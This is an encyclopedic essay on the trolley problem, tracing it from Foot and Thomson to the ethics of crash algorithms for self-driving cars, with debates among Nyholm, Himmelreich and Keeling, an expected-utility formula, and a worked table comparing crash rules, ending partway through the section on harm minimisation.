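# The Trolley Problem and AI Systems That Make Life-and-Death Decisions

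## What the trolley problem is and how it reached AI

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may kill some people to save others. It is named after a story about a runaway tram that will run over five people unless somebody steers it onto a side track, where it will run over one. Philosophers have argued about the story and its many variants since 1967. From about 2015, the trolley problem also became the usual way to discuss the ethics of self-driving cars, whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. Researchers now put the problem to language models as well.

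### The classic cases

The trolley problem first appeared in an essay on abortion, Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which compares two cases. In the first, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit, and the judge can save them only by framing and executing an innocent man. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can steer from a narrow track where five men are working to another with one man on it. In both cases, one person dies if the five are saved. Yet most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man. Foot added a pair of medical cases, in which doctors may refuse one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five others could each live on a fifth of it, but may not kill somebody to get "spare parts" for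 the sick.

The spare-parts idea gets only a few lines in that essay. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, turned it into the case now called Transplant. A surgeon has five dying patients. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he refuses. Everybody Thomson consulted thought that the tram driver may turn the tram but the surgeon may not cut the man up.

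Thomson also invented the two versions that most people know today. In Bystander at the Switch, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by standing next to a switch can send the trolley towards the one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people would throw the switch, but very few would push the man.

### Why the verdicts differ

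Foot's explanation rests on the distinction between doing and allowing, or between causing a harm and failing to prevent it, which she put in terms of negative and positive duties. A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, a positive duty is a duty to help them, and negative duties are normally stricter. The tram driver will run somebody over whatever he does, so he has a negative duty to the five and to the one, and he should do the least injury he can. If the judge and the surgeon refuse to kill, they injure nobody but fail to rescue five people, and the duty to rescue does not justify killing. In the scarce drug case, both duties are positive, so it can be right to help the greater number.

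The bystander case refutes this answer, or at least seriously weakens it. A bystander who leaves the switch alone kills no one but lets five people die, so the bystander, like the surgeon, must choose between killing one and letting five die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not throw the switch, but in 1985 Thomson was confident that the bystander may throw it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a good argument, due to the philosopher Frances Kamm, that doing harm is morally different from allowing it. If there were five people on each track, and killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander could either turn the trolley or leave it alone. But it seems clear that they must leave it alone. So if turning the trolley from five people toward one is permissible, something must outweigh the difference between doing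 and allowing harm, and the puzzle is to identify it.

The other main explanation is based on what the agent intends. Under the doctrine of double effect, which has a long history in Catholic moral theology, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber but think the tactical bomber may be justified.

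Applied to trolleys, the test is roughly whether the agent's plan would still work if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The bystander's plan would work even better. The surgeon's plan would fail because it requires the young man's organs, and the footbridge plan would fail because it requires the heavy man's body.

That sorts these three cases correctly but gets others wrong. Foot imagined doctors who could save five hospital patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot move. Nobody wants or needs the sixth patient's death, yet making the gas still seems wrong. The same test errs in the opposite direction in Thomson's loop case, where the side track curves round and rejoins the main one, so that the trolley would hit the five from behind if the body of the one person on the side track did not stop it. The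 bystander now needs that person to be hit, but Thomson could not believe that a bit of extra track made turning the trolley wrong.

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and because the means he uses, moving a trolley from one track to another, does not in itself wrong anyone. Shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. In 2008 she gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley. She argued that few bystanders would turn it onto themselves if they could, and that someone unwilling to make that sacrifice may not impose it on a stranger. William FitzPatrick answered that morality cannot demand so extreme a sacrifice, and that the reasons for limiting the damage remain. Philosophers have not settled the matter, so designers have no agreed answer to follow.

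The dispute matters for machines because an obvious rule for one that may hurt people is harm minimisation, which means choosing the action with the least total expected harm. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, points out that if harm were all that mattered, the surgeon would be obliged to operate, which almost nobody accepts. Harm minimisation is therefore a contested moral position, even when a specification presents it as ordinary engineering.

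### A trolley case and the trolley problem

Philosophers and journalists tend to mean different things by "the trolley problem", which causes much confusion. A trolley case is an imagined choice between two actions with known outcomes, each of which harms different people. Keeling gives a version for cars with four conditions: the car must take one of two actions, the consequences of both are known, each action spreads benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither action satisfies every party.

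The trolley problem is the philosophical question of why it seems permissible to kill one person to save five in some such cases but not in others. Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem* (a 2023 essay collection with the same title as Thomson's paper) that the problem proper arises only when we compare two cases with the same harms but different verdicts. The cases need not involve a trolley. Kamm (2024), for example, would include the question of whether one may redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a small country town.

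A newspaper that asks whether a car should hit the grandmother or the child is posing a trolley case, not the trolley problem. *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Lawlor, 2022) gives an example of the problem as it applies to cars: if we should divert the trolley, how can we justify saying that a car should not swerve in an apparently similar situation?

### From trams to software

As early as 1996, in *Morality, Mortality*, Kamm imagined an automated ambulance that somebody has to program in advance, either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if this means running into pedestrians, or never to do so. Nyholm revived the example in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023). In the ambulance case, unlike the tram stories, someone who is not there makes the decision long before the emergency. Justice Everywhere's *What,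 if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes a similar case, in which a trolley is carrying an injured passenger to hospital and a person is trapped on the track ahead. The driver has to stop, even though the passenger will die, because driving on would do harm, while stopping would only allow it.

Trolley cases were applied to driverless trains before driverless cars. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) noted that driverless trains were already common at airports and were spreading to city metros, and asked whether trolley cases might be one of the first frontiers for building ethics into machines. If a system could tell that five railway workers were on one track and a child on the other, they asked, would we want it to use that information? Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen repeated the argument almost word for word in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. But in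 a magazine article that year, *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach judged that computers running power grids, financial networks or lethal weapons were likelier than trains to harm large numbers of people. The complaint that trolley cases distract from bigger risks is thus about as old as their use for machines, and Wallach, who helped introduce them, made it himself.

Self-driving cars became the main example in the 2010s. In a late 2012 essay for *The New Yorker*, quoted in Boing Boing's *Google's driver-less cars and robot morality* (2012), the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined a car crossing a bridge at fifty miles an hour when a school bus carrying forty children crosses its path. He asked whether the car should swerve and put its owner at risk. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) dates the first papers on the subject in philosophy and ethics journals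 to 2014, a few years after legal scholars began writing about it.

Early papers by the engineer Noah Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin made the subject respectable by arguing that even excellent self-driving cars will sometimes be unable to stop in time, because they are heavy and fast and share the road with unpredictable people. Handing control back to a human at the last second often won't work because people react too slowly. In some of these situations, the car will have a choice between options that put different people at risk. Whoever writes the software therefore determines, on purpose or by default, how that risk is distributed. Lin called the trolley problem "one that may now occur in the real world".

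The press began comparing driverless-car crashes to the trolley problem around 2015, when *The Washington Post* ran the headline "Driverless Cars Are Colliding with the Creepy Trolley Problem". The Moral Machine, an online survey that asked millions of people about cartoon crashes, brought more coverage in 2018. By 2019, a trade magazine was reporting that some experts wanted trolley dilemmas kept out of policy. Nyholm interprets the series of headlines as a hype cycle. Philosophers still disagree about whether comparing trolley cases with real crashes is useful.

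The discussion now covers more than cars. Hospitals and transplant services use scoring systems to rank patients for scarce organs, beds or treatment, a problem closer to Foot's scarce drug case than to her tram case. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Language models answer moral questions from the public, including trolley cases, and also work as agents that carry out tasks.

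### How a self-driving car chooses a path

The software in a self-driving car runs in a loop, and nothing in the car is much like the trolley problem's two-position lever. Perception software takes raw data from cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It turns the data into a map of nearby objects, such as a van, a cyclist or a kerb, each with a position, a speed and a margin of error. Prediction software then estimates where each moving object may be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, a cyclist will probably ride straight on but might swing out round a parked van.

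The planner, another part of the software, then generates possible paths for the car itself, scores them and picks one. A path loses points for passing too close to somebody, breaking a traffic rule, braking hard or wasting time. Engineers set the weights of these penalties by hand or fit them to examples of good driving. The car starts to follow the chosen path, and within a fraction of a second the loop runs again with new data. In some newer designs, one large neural network handles most of these steps, which makes it harder to say where in the system a moral rule would go.

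Much of a path's score depends on its risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. A path with one chance in a thousand of killing someone carries the same risk as a path with one chance in a hundred of an injury a tenth as bad. In an unavoidable crash, every available manoeuvre is likely to harm someone, so every path scores badly. The planner picks the least bad path using the same arithmetic it uses on an empty road.

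Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, thinks that people who dismiss trolley cases as too rare have missed the point. He describes them in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* as an abstraction for trade-offs that also occur in ordinary driving, where a car's position in its lane or how aggressively it overtakes shifts risk between cyclists, passengers and pedestrians. These trade-offs are much more common than a forced choice between two deaths, and evidence that one occurs is not automatically evidence that the other does.

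### What would make the problem pressing

"AI safety" covers two jobs. One is preventing accidents with deployed systems, such as the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The other is preventing catastrophe from systems that escape human control or that people misuse. The machine ethics literature contains conflicting views on the second. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate us. Three years later, Wallach raised the prospect of machines that might want to override their restraints, and argued that moral dispositions therefore belong in the foundations of a system. Work on this is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers and users intend. An answer to a trolley case could at most help the makers choose those aims, but it would not make the system pursue them.

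A problem can matter a lot for one of these jobs and hardly at all for the other, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each kind of system.

How often do the dilemmas occur? For cars this means forced choices between victims per million miles, say, and not crashes in general.

A rare dilemma can still deserve attention if it would kill thousands, and a common one may not if the options differ only slightly. The relevant quantity is the harm that a better choice would avoid, which can be far smaller than the total harm in the event.

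If engineers would write the same planner whichever side won the argument over the trolley problem, or could not write the winning rule into it, the argument is not urgent for safety, though it may still be good philosophy.

Another test is whether the question is neglected, because an extra year of work does more good on a serious problem that few people are studying than on one that already has its own surveys, conferences and headlines. *The New Trolley Problem* lists complaints from critics that roughly match these tests: that real cars will never meet such cases, that nobody will program cars by starting from ethical principles, and that other ethical questions about cars are more pressing. Each complaint is at least partly a factual claim.

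## Whether trolley cases tell us anything about real crashes

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, made one of the first full-length arguments against comparing car crashes with trolley cases. They begin with a crash that closely resembles a trolley case. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers, all of whom would die in a head-on collision. The car can save them by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids think the resemblance is superficial. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, set out four objections, two of which he believed to be new, and Keeling replied to both papers in 2019.

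People use a case like this in three ways. They can use it to predict that cars will really meet such situations, or to test a moral principle, as they use Transplant to test harm minimisation. They can also use it to decide how to program a car, by working out the right answer to the case and making the car do that. Critics and defenders often have different uses in mind, and an objection that defeats one use may not affect another.

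### Who decides, and when

The bystander at the switch is one person with a few seconds to choose. A self-driving car reacts in a fraction of a second, but Nyholm and Smids argue that the morally important decisions come much earlier, when people such as manufacturers, engineers, lawyers, risk experts and ordinary citizens settle how the car will respond. These people have to reach some agreement, and they can consider anything they think relevant. The bystander may consider only how many people are on each track and what it would take to save them. The driver of an ordinary car who suddenly has to hit either one person or five is closer to the bystander than any programmer is. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whom Nyholm and Smids cite, add that engineers can revise software over time, while a trolley story happens once, and that everybody on a road is in danger, unlike the bystander.

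The difference in timing does not stop trolley cases from testing principles, because a case can include a programmer, as Kamm's automated ambulance case does. But timing may change the answers. Nyholm and Smids mention in a footnote that minimising expected deaths may be easier to justify as a policy made in advance than as a driver's choice on the spot. Before anybody knows who will be in the car and who will be on the pavement, a rule that saves five people instead of one gives each person a better chance of surviving. This assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in either place, which is not true of somebody who walks everywhere. Once the truck is coming, the pedestrian has an obvious complaint. A verdict about the bystander therefore can't simply become an instruction for a car.

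### Responsibility

Students learning about the trolley problem often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man off the bridge. Nyholm observes that teachers usually tell them to set the law aside and say what would be right. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks setting the law aside ruins the exercise. In real life, public agencies or regulated companies run the trains, the law keeps bystanders away from the switches, and anyone who meddled with one would be criminally responsible for the result.

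Nyholm and Smids think Wood goes too far, since unrealistic examples can be useful in philosophy, but they agree that nobody can set responsibility aside for cars. People have to answer in advance for how the cars behave and afterwards for the harm they do. Two crashes in 2016 raised this issue. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus, and Tesla denied all responsibility when a man using its Autopilot system died later that year.

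Responsibility also affects who should bear the danger. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, whom Nyholm discusses, point out that the people on the tracks are all equally innocent, while a real crash may be one person's fault. If a reckless driver created the danger, it seems fair for that driver to bear more of it than a careful one. The trolley literature is little help here because philosophers deliberately removed responsibility from their cases.

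Keeling accepts that trolley cases omit fault and any special duty that a manufacturer may owe its passengers. He says that no set of imagined cases could give the whole answer, but that one missing factor does not make another irrelevant. If a case shows that harm is not the only thing that matters, a defender of harm minimisation cannot reply that real crashes involve responsibility too, because that concedes the point.

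This is a good defence of trolley cases as counterexamples, but a less convincing one of drawing positive lessons from them. Keeling writes that a property such as letting people die is either morally relevant or it isn't, but a property could matter a lot in one setting and very little in another. For example, the difference between killing and letting die might shrink when the person killed caused the danger. Himmelreich makes the general point that whether a principle extends from one situation to another is itself a moral question.

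Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest adding the missing details to trolley cases. A case can specify who is legally liable and what they stand to lose from each choice, or it can give the switch only an 80 per cent chance of working. This answers the objection that trolley cases must ignore liability and uncertainty. But each added detail makes it harder to tell which one is responsible for the verdict, and the method was meant to isolate one factor at a time.

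### Certainty and risk

The bystander knows exactly what will happen on each track. Nyholm and Smids use their truck example to show how little a car's software could predict. It may identify the type of truck but not the weight of its load, and it can only estimate the road's grip. The truck driver may steer back, or brake half a second before impact and make the collision much less severe. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health, and whether they are drunk or wearing seat belts. The pedestrian may jump out of the way. Himmelreich adds that even whether a collision is unavoidable is a matter of probability.

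These details can change the moral answer. Many people would refuse to swerve if swerving was certain to kill the pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids ask what they would say if the chance of killing him was 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and suggest that many would accept a 1 per cent chance to save five lives. Trolley cases never require such a judgement. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes.

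Keeling answers with the standard formula for decisions under risk. On the best-known rule, expected utility maximisation, the car should take the action that satisfies

$$\underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the car, such as swerving or keeping straight on, and $a$ is any one of them.
- $\omega_1, \ldots, \omega_n$ are the possible ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual. In a simple case there are two: the pedestrian steps into the road, or stays on the kerb.
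- $cr(\omega_i)$ is the car's credence in $\omega_i$, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely that possibility is.
- $x_i$ is the outcome of doing $a$ if $\omega_i$ turns out to be actual.
- $u(x_i)$ is the utility of that outcome, a number for how good or bad it is morally.
- The sum $\Sigma$ adds up credence times utility over all the possibilities, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest total.

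Utility can reflect more than the number of deaths. Designers can assign a lower utility to an outcome in which the car kills a pedestrian than to one in which it lets a pedestrian die. In a trolley case, one possibility has a credence of 1 and the others have 0, so the formula reduces to comparing utilities. Keeling argues that risk affects the $cr$ part of the formula, while trolley cases are about the $u$ part. Designers need to decide what counts as utility before they can usefully calculate expected utility.

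The formula can even reproduce the pattern Nyholm and Smids describe. Suppose the truck will certainly kill the five passengers if the car stays in its lane, and swerving will certainly save them. Count each passenger's death as a loss of 1 and killing the pedestrian as a loss of $K$. If swerving has a probability $p$ of killing the pedestrian, the car should swerve when $pK$ is less than 5. Someone who would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill the pedestrian must think $K$ is more than 5. If they would also refuse at 10 per cent but swerve at 1 per cent, $K$ must lie between 50 and 500.

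So the two kinds of reasoning are less separate than Nyholm and Smids claim. But an engineer can learn little from a trolley case. A verdict on the version with certain outcomes shows only that $K$ is more than 5, and a planner that has to weigh a small chance of killing somebody needs a much more precise value of $K$.

A deeper problem is that many people who think killing is worse than letting die see the rule against killing as a constraint, which one may not break even for a good result. They don't treat killing as a harm to multiply by its probability. An absolute ban on any chance of killing would forbid all driving. A weaker ban needs a cut-off, and cases in which the outcomes are certain don't supply one. Himmelreich quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who writes that of the principles that came out of forty years of trolley cases, "none can handle the problem of garden-variety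 risk". Keeling's reply works well for people who accept expected utility but much less well for those who don't, including many of the philosophers who care most about trolley cases.

### Whether a car could ever be in one

In the same year as Nyholm and Smids, the engineer Noah Goodall published a paper urging people to move from trolley problems to risk management. Himmelreich lists the weaknesses it finds in trolley problems: there are nearly always more than two options, nobody knows the outcomes or the surroundings for certain, and such dilemmas are rare. These points are easy to make, which is a danger for the wider subject. If the public thinks the trolley problem is all there is to the ethics of self-driving cars, anyone who shows that trolley cases are unrealistic will seem to have shown that the cars raise no ethical questions.

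Himmelreich does not think rarity is a good objection, because even rare situations will happen eventually if enough cars drive enough miles, and the software has to do something when they do. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, a 2018 paper by Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, similarly argues that a car in an unavoidable crash will react in some way, whether or not anybody planned the reaction. Finding out how often such crashes happen requires crash records.

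Himmelreich argues that a trolley case may be close to impossible on a real road. The car must be unable to avoid a collision yet able to choose who gets hurt, and these two conditions tend to exclude each other. If the car's systems have failed badly enough to make a crash unavoidable, they have probably failed too badly to choose.

If instead everything works and a pedestrian suddenly appears, the car may have to hit either the pedestrian or a wall. At low speed it has time to choose, but the harms are unequal, since the pedestrian might die and the passenger might only be injured. At a speed high enough for the wall to kill the passenger, the car probably has too little control left to choose. Himmelreich allows that the slow car may be unable to stop, so his argument is more careful than the short version people often give, which is that any car slow enough to choose could also stop.

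The argument is clever but seems too narrow, because it covers only a choice between a pedestrian and a passenger in which all the harm comes from the car's own speed. In the truck case, much of the danger comes from the truck, so a slow car in perfect working order could still face a deadly choice. Keeling gives a similar example, in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a bridge and the car can hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. The argument also leaves out a choice between two pedestrians, either of whom might die at ordinary city speeds, when a car can still steer. Himmelreich says that he has only raised a worry, since the answer depends on engineering facts he cannot settle. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (Davnall, 2019) makes a different argument, that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice.

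Keeling doubts Himmelreich's conclusion that cars will never meet trolley cases, but he grants it for the sake of argument because he thinks it proves very little. It would make trolley cases irrelevant only if imagined cases had to occur in order to matter. The ideal gas law in physics suggests that they don't. It describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts quite well how many real gases behave. Keeling argues that an unreal case can similarly show how one property of an action affects whether the action is permissible, and real actions may have that property too.

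The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses trolley cases because they will never happen. But physicists can measure a real gas to find out where the law breaks down, and there is no such measurement for whether a moral principle still holds once risk and fault come back in. Keeling responds by putting the burden of proof on the critics. He argues that designers should assume doing and allowing don't work radically differently in real crashes unless critics have good reason to think they do.

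He also offers a case much closer to traffic than Transplant. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill several people. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid, leaving the crowd unharmed. Keeling thinks the car may brake, and that requiring it to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram him.

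Keeling is arguing against a paper by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm, and that trolley dilemmas will not help anyone reach it. Keeling agrees that trolley cases will not make a car better at avoiding harm, but compares the complaint to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. He is a little unfair to them, since a "main safety goal" need not be the only thing that matters morally. But the case does count against anyone who thinks avoiding harm is all that matters morally, even if no motorcyclist ever skids in quite this way.

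Himmelreich would rather study ordinary driving. In an article for The Conversation, he recalls his surprise when engineers at Stanford spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. Any car going faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody wants all traffic to move that slowly, so somebody has to decide how much danger to accept. Human drivers decide by feel, each for one car, while software applies the same decision to every car that runs it, which is what Himmelreich means by "Algorithms become policy". Copying human drivers would not solve the problem, because they are often unfair. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones.

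The law can create bad incentives too. Damages in the United States depend partly on the income a victim's family loses, so manufacturers would have a financial reason to make cars drive more carefully in rich areas.

These examples are a good reason to pay more attention to crosswalks. They are weaker evidence that trolley cases are irrelevant, because anyone who sets a car's speed at a crosswalk also needs values for the $u$ in Keeling's formula.

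### Software that learns

The strongest objection to using trolley cases as programming instructions concerns how engineers build the software. Himmelreich points out that a trolley case suits a "top-down" system, in which designers write explicit rules and the machine applies them. Much of modern AI is "bottom-up", in which a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and often nobody can say which rule, if any, it is following. Engineers may therefore have no way to insert a philosopher's rule for unavoidable crashes into such a system.

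Keeling concedes this. Some philosophers have written "collision optimisation algorithms", which take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Derek Leben's, for example, is a form of maximin. It compares everybody's chances of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance. Keeling calls the objection decisive against proposals of this kind, and also rejects them because a car may not know how many people the crash involves, let alone each person's chance of surviving it.

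He may have conceded slightly too much. Engineers still set some of a planner's penalties by hand, and they could adjust those to reflect a moral view. But a planner lacks the information that a rule like Leben's requires.

Keeling defends the other uses of trolley cases with a distinction from utilitarian ethics. A decision procedure is a method for working out what to do, while a criterion of rightness says what makes an action right. A utilitarian can believe that the right action is the one with the best results and still advise people not to calculate results constantly, since they might do more good by being grateful and kind. On this view, trolley cases help us find the criterion, and engineers work out the procedure.

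Keeling's example is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, an event that kills one person may be justified if that event is itself the saving of more people, but not if it is only a means to saving them. Turning the trolley saves the five and kills the one in a single event, whereas pushing the man off the footbridge kills him as a means to saving the five. Keeling does not defend the principle, but he thinks philosophers could bring this kind of consideration to engineers while a car is still being designed.

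Basl and Behrends show that designers can correctly apply the lesson of a trolley case and still build a car that would sometimes make the opposite choice in a similar situation. They imagine two programmers choosing training examples for a car's software. One wants to include many unavoidable crashes because getting them right is so important. The other wants to leave them out because they are very rare and training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even get it into more crashes. If both programmers have concluded from the standard trolley case that a car should save as many lives as possible, the second may well have the better plan for doing that. In a few odd situations, though, the finished car might veer into five people to spare one.

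The most useful argument in this dispute is probably that designers choose a way of behaving for all the situations a car will meet, and a change that improves the outcome in one can make others worse. Even a correct verdict on a trolley case may therefore be the wrong instruction for a car in the same situation, but trolley cases still have a role in choosing principles.

### A moral answer or a political one

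People disagree deeply about trolley cases, and Himmelreich doubts that any solution would win broad acceptance. He concludes that these cases pose the wrong kind of question for designers, because they call for one person's moral choice. A society that allows self-driving cars on its roads has the political task of finding rules that people with different values can live with.

According to Nyholm, Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo told an interviewer at the 2016 Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside them first. After an outcry, he said that his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had made no such decision.

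Keeling agrees that the rules need broad acceptance but denies that this rules out moral argument. The laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral reasons, and the public accepts them. Acceptance is also not enough, because if a society agreed on an immoral rule for its cars, there would be a moral reason to reject it. He also objects that Himmelreich has made the matter a "social choice" problem. In economics, that means finding a formula that combines everybody's preferences into one collective ranking, so that the preferences alone determine the answer.

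Neither reply is fully convincing. Almost everyone already agrees that theft and murder are wrong, so those laws are poor evidence that the public would accept a contested answer to a trolley case. Nyholm also points out that Himmelreich was using "social choice" loosely, to mean something closer to John Rawls's idea of an agreement that people with different moral outlooks can all support.

Without that misunderstanding, Keeling and Himmelreich hold similar views. Keeling admits that the problem has a political side, and Himmelreich has no reason to ban moral arguments from politics. Himmelreich's objection rules out having a philosopher or a company solve the case and install the solution, but people can still use trolley cases as arguments while a society decides.

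### Cars without intentions

The philosopher Simon Beard rejects the comparison for a different reason. In *The problem with the trolley problem*, he argues that trolley cases are about whether it is worse to harm somebody intentionally than to let harm happen. Cars have no intentions, so for them the two are no different, and the trolley problem doesn't apply to them.

Part of this argument rests on a mistake about the original case. The one person's death does nothing to save the five, but Beard describes the driver who turns the trolley as intentionally killing one person as a means of saving them. The distinction between doing and allowing harm also need not depend on intentions, since a driver who runs somebody over by accident has still done harm.

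A better version of Beard's point is that moral constraints apply only to moral agents. Lightning does not wrong the person it strikes, and perhaps a car is more like lightning than like a driver. The philosopher Fiona Woollard considers this in the post for Justice Everywhere and replies with a case in which a self-driving car, rather than a trolley, is carrying a passenger to hospital. She thinks the car should have to stop for the trapped pedestrian, just as a human driver would, and that nobody should be happy with a car that has no constraint against running people over.

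She admits that the exact form of the constraint is unsettled. People treat an ordinary car almost as part of the driver's body, so they see whatever the car does as something the driver does. Nobody yet has as clear a sense of who, if anyone, does what a self-driving car does. That makes the lessons of trolley cases harder to apply, but it isn't a reason to reject them.

Beard is more persuasive about what the story leaves out. In the story, the trolley's brakes fail and nobody is to blame, but a self-driving car has to monitor its own condition constantly, and somebody has to decide what risk of brake failure is acceptable and when the car should pull over and call for help. Regulators have made such decisions for years, with some odd results, such as requiring aeroplanes to be much safer than cars.

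### Whether the comparison is itself wrong

Nyholm describes two critics who have written about cars and think there is something immoral about asking these questions at all. John Harris, replying to the Moral Machine survey in 2020, argues that a society should make life-and-death decisions through slow legal and moral deliberation, not by collecting gut reactions to cartoons. He also objects to a car that "targets" some people and spares others, because this would let a machine condemn people to death. Nassim JafariNaimi argues that the trolley comparison imposes a utilitarian way of thinking that turns everything into numbers, whereas real situations are deeply uncertain, our own place in them matters, and our actions have effects far beyond the immediate result.

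Wood is similarly uneasy about trolley cases in general, and quotes the novelist Dorothy Allison with approval. When asked whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one, Allison refused to answer and said the only decent question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" takes almost the opposite view, that it would be wrong not to ask the public. It argues that self-driving cars could eventually save many lives, but only if people are willing to use them, and people may refuse if the cars behave in ways they find unacceptable.

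Harris has a strong point against turning survey answers directly into rules for cars, though asking people what they think doesn't rule out deliberating afterwards. JafariNaimi's charge of utilitarianism fits some of the cartoons much better than it fits the philosophy. Foot, Thomson and Kamm used trolley cases to argue that the number of lives saved is not all that matters, which is why Hübner and White want to bring those early papers back into the discussion. They are especially interested in the difference between people involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not.

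Allison's answer is right about priorities, since preventing a dilemma is better than solving one well. A carmaker should put far more effort into detecting pedestrians in time than into choosing between them. But it still needs some plan for the dilemmas it fails to prevent.

### Whether to trust the verdicts

Most of these objections do little to undermine the use of trolley cases to test principles, but the last part of Himmelreich's critique does challenge it. He doubts that people's reactions to such abstract and unfamiliar situations are good evidence about morality. He cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who worries that people's verdicts on trolley stories may depend on details with no "genuine moral significance".

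The psychologist Joshua Greene's experiments give some support to this worry. Most people think it is wrong to push the heavy man off the footbridge, but a majority think it is acceptable to throw a switch that drops him through a trapdoor onto the track. It is hard to see why a trapdoor would make killing him more acceptable. If reactions to trolley cases depend on details like this, reactions to similar cases about cars are probably no more reliable.

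How serious this problem is depends on what a verdict is used to support. Almost everybody agrees that the surgeon may not cut up the healthy young man, and most people would keep that belief whatever psychologists discovered about reactions to the footbridge case. Cases of that kind can still refute a crude principle such as harm minimisation. The problem is much more serious for detailed principles like Kamm's, which philosophers construct by comparing their reactions to dozens of slightly different stories. If some of those reactions are noise, a principle that fits all of them fits the noise as well. Trolley cases are therefore more useful to designers for rejecting simple rules than for finding a subtle rule to replace them.

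By 2023, Nyholm held a milder view than the one in his paper with Smids. He describes three approaches to the ethics of crashes: using only trolley cases, never using them, or using them alongside other methods such as legal reasoning. He chooses the third. He thinks some of the arguments for comparing trolley cases with real crashes are surely sound, and that even where the comparison fails, explaining why helps to identify what matters about real crashes. In his view, not every researcher has to study the comparison, because they can divide the work.

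Pluralism is a sensible view about method, since it would be odd to forbid a tool that sometimes works. But the claim that a failed comparison is still useful proves very little. Comparing car crashes with shipwrecks or duels would also bring out what is distinctive about car crashes, but that wouldn't justify spending ten years on duels. Researchers who accept pluralism can use trolley cases, but they still need some other way to decide how much time the cases deserve.

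## Rules proposed and adopted for unavoidable crashes

Trolley cases can help people reject a simple rule, but a car's designers still have to choose some rule. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several for unavoidable crashes, and they disagree even about fairly simple cases. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car with one passenger comes round a bend and finds two pedestrians in its lane, too close for it to stop. It can brake in a straight line, or brake and swerve into the next lane, where there is a cyclist. The table gives each person's chance of dying.

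| | Go straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| First pedestrian | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second pedestrian | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0.6 |
| Passenger | 0 | 0.05 |
| Expected deaths | 0.8 | 0.65 |

No real car could produce figures this exact, and they leave out injuries, but they are good enough for comparing the rules.

### Harm minimisation

A harm-minimising car adds up the chances of death for each option and swerves, because the expected deaths are 0.65 if it swerves and 0.8 if it doesn't. Over a hundred such crashes, swerving would save about fifteen lives.

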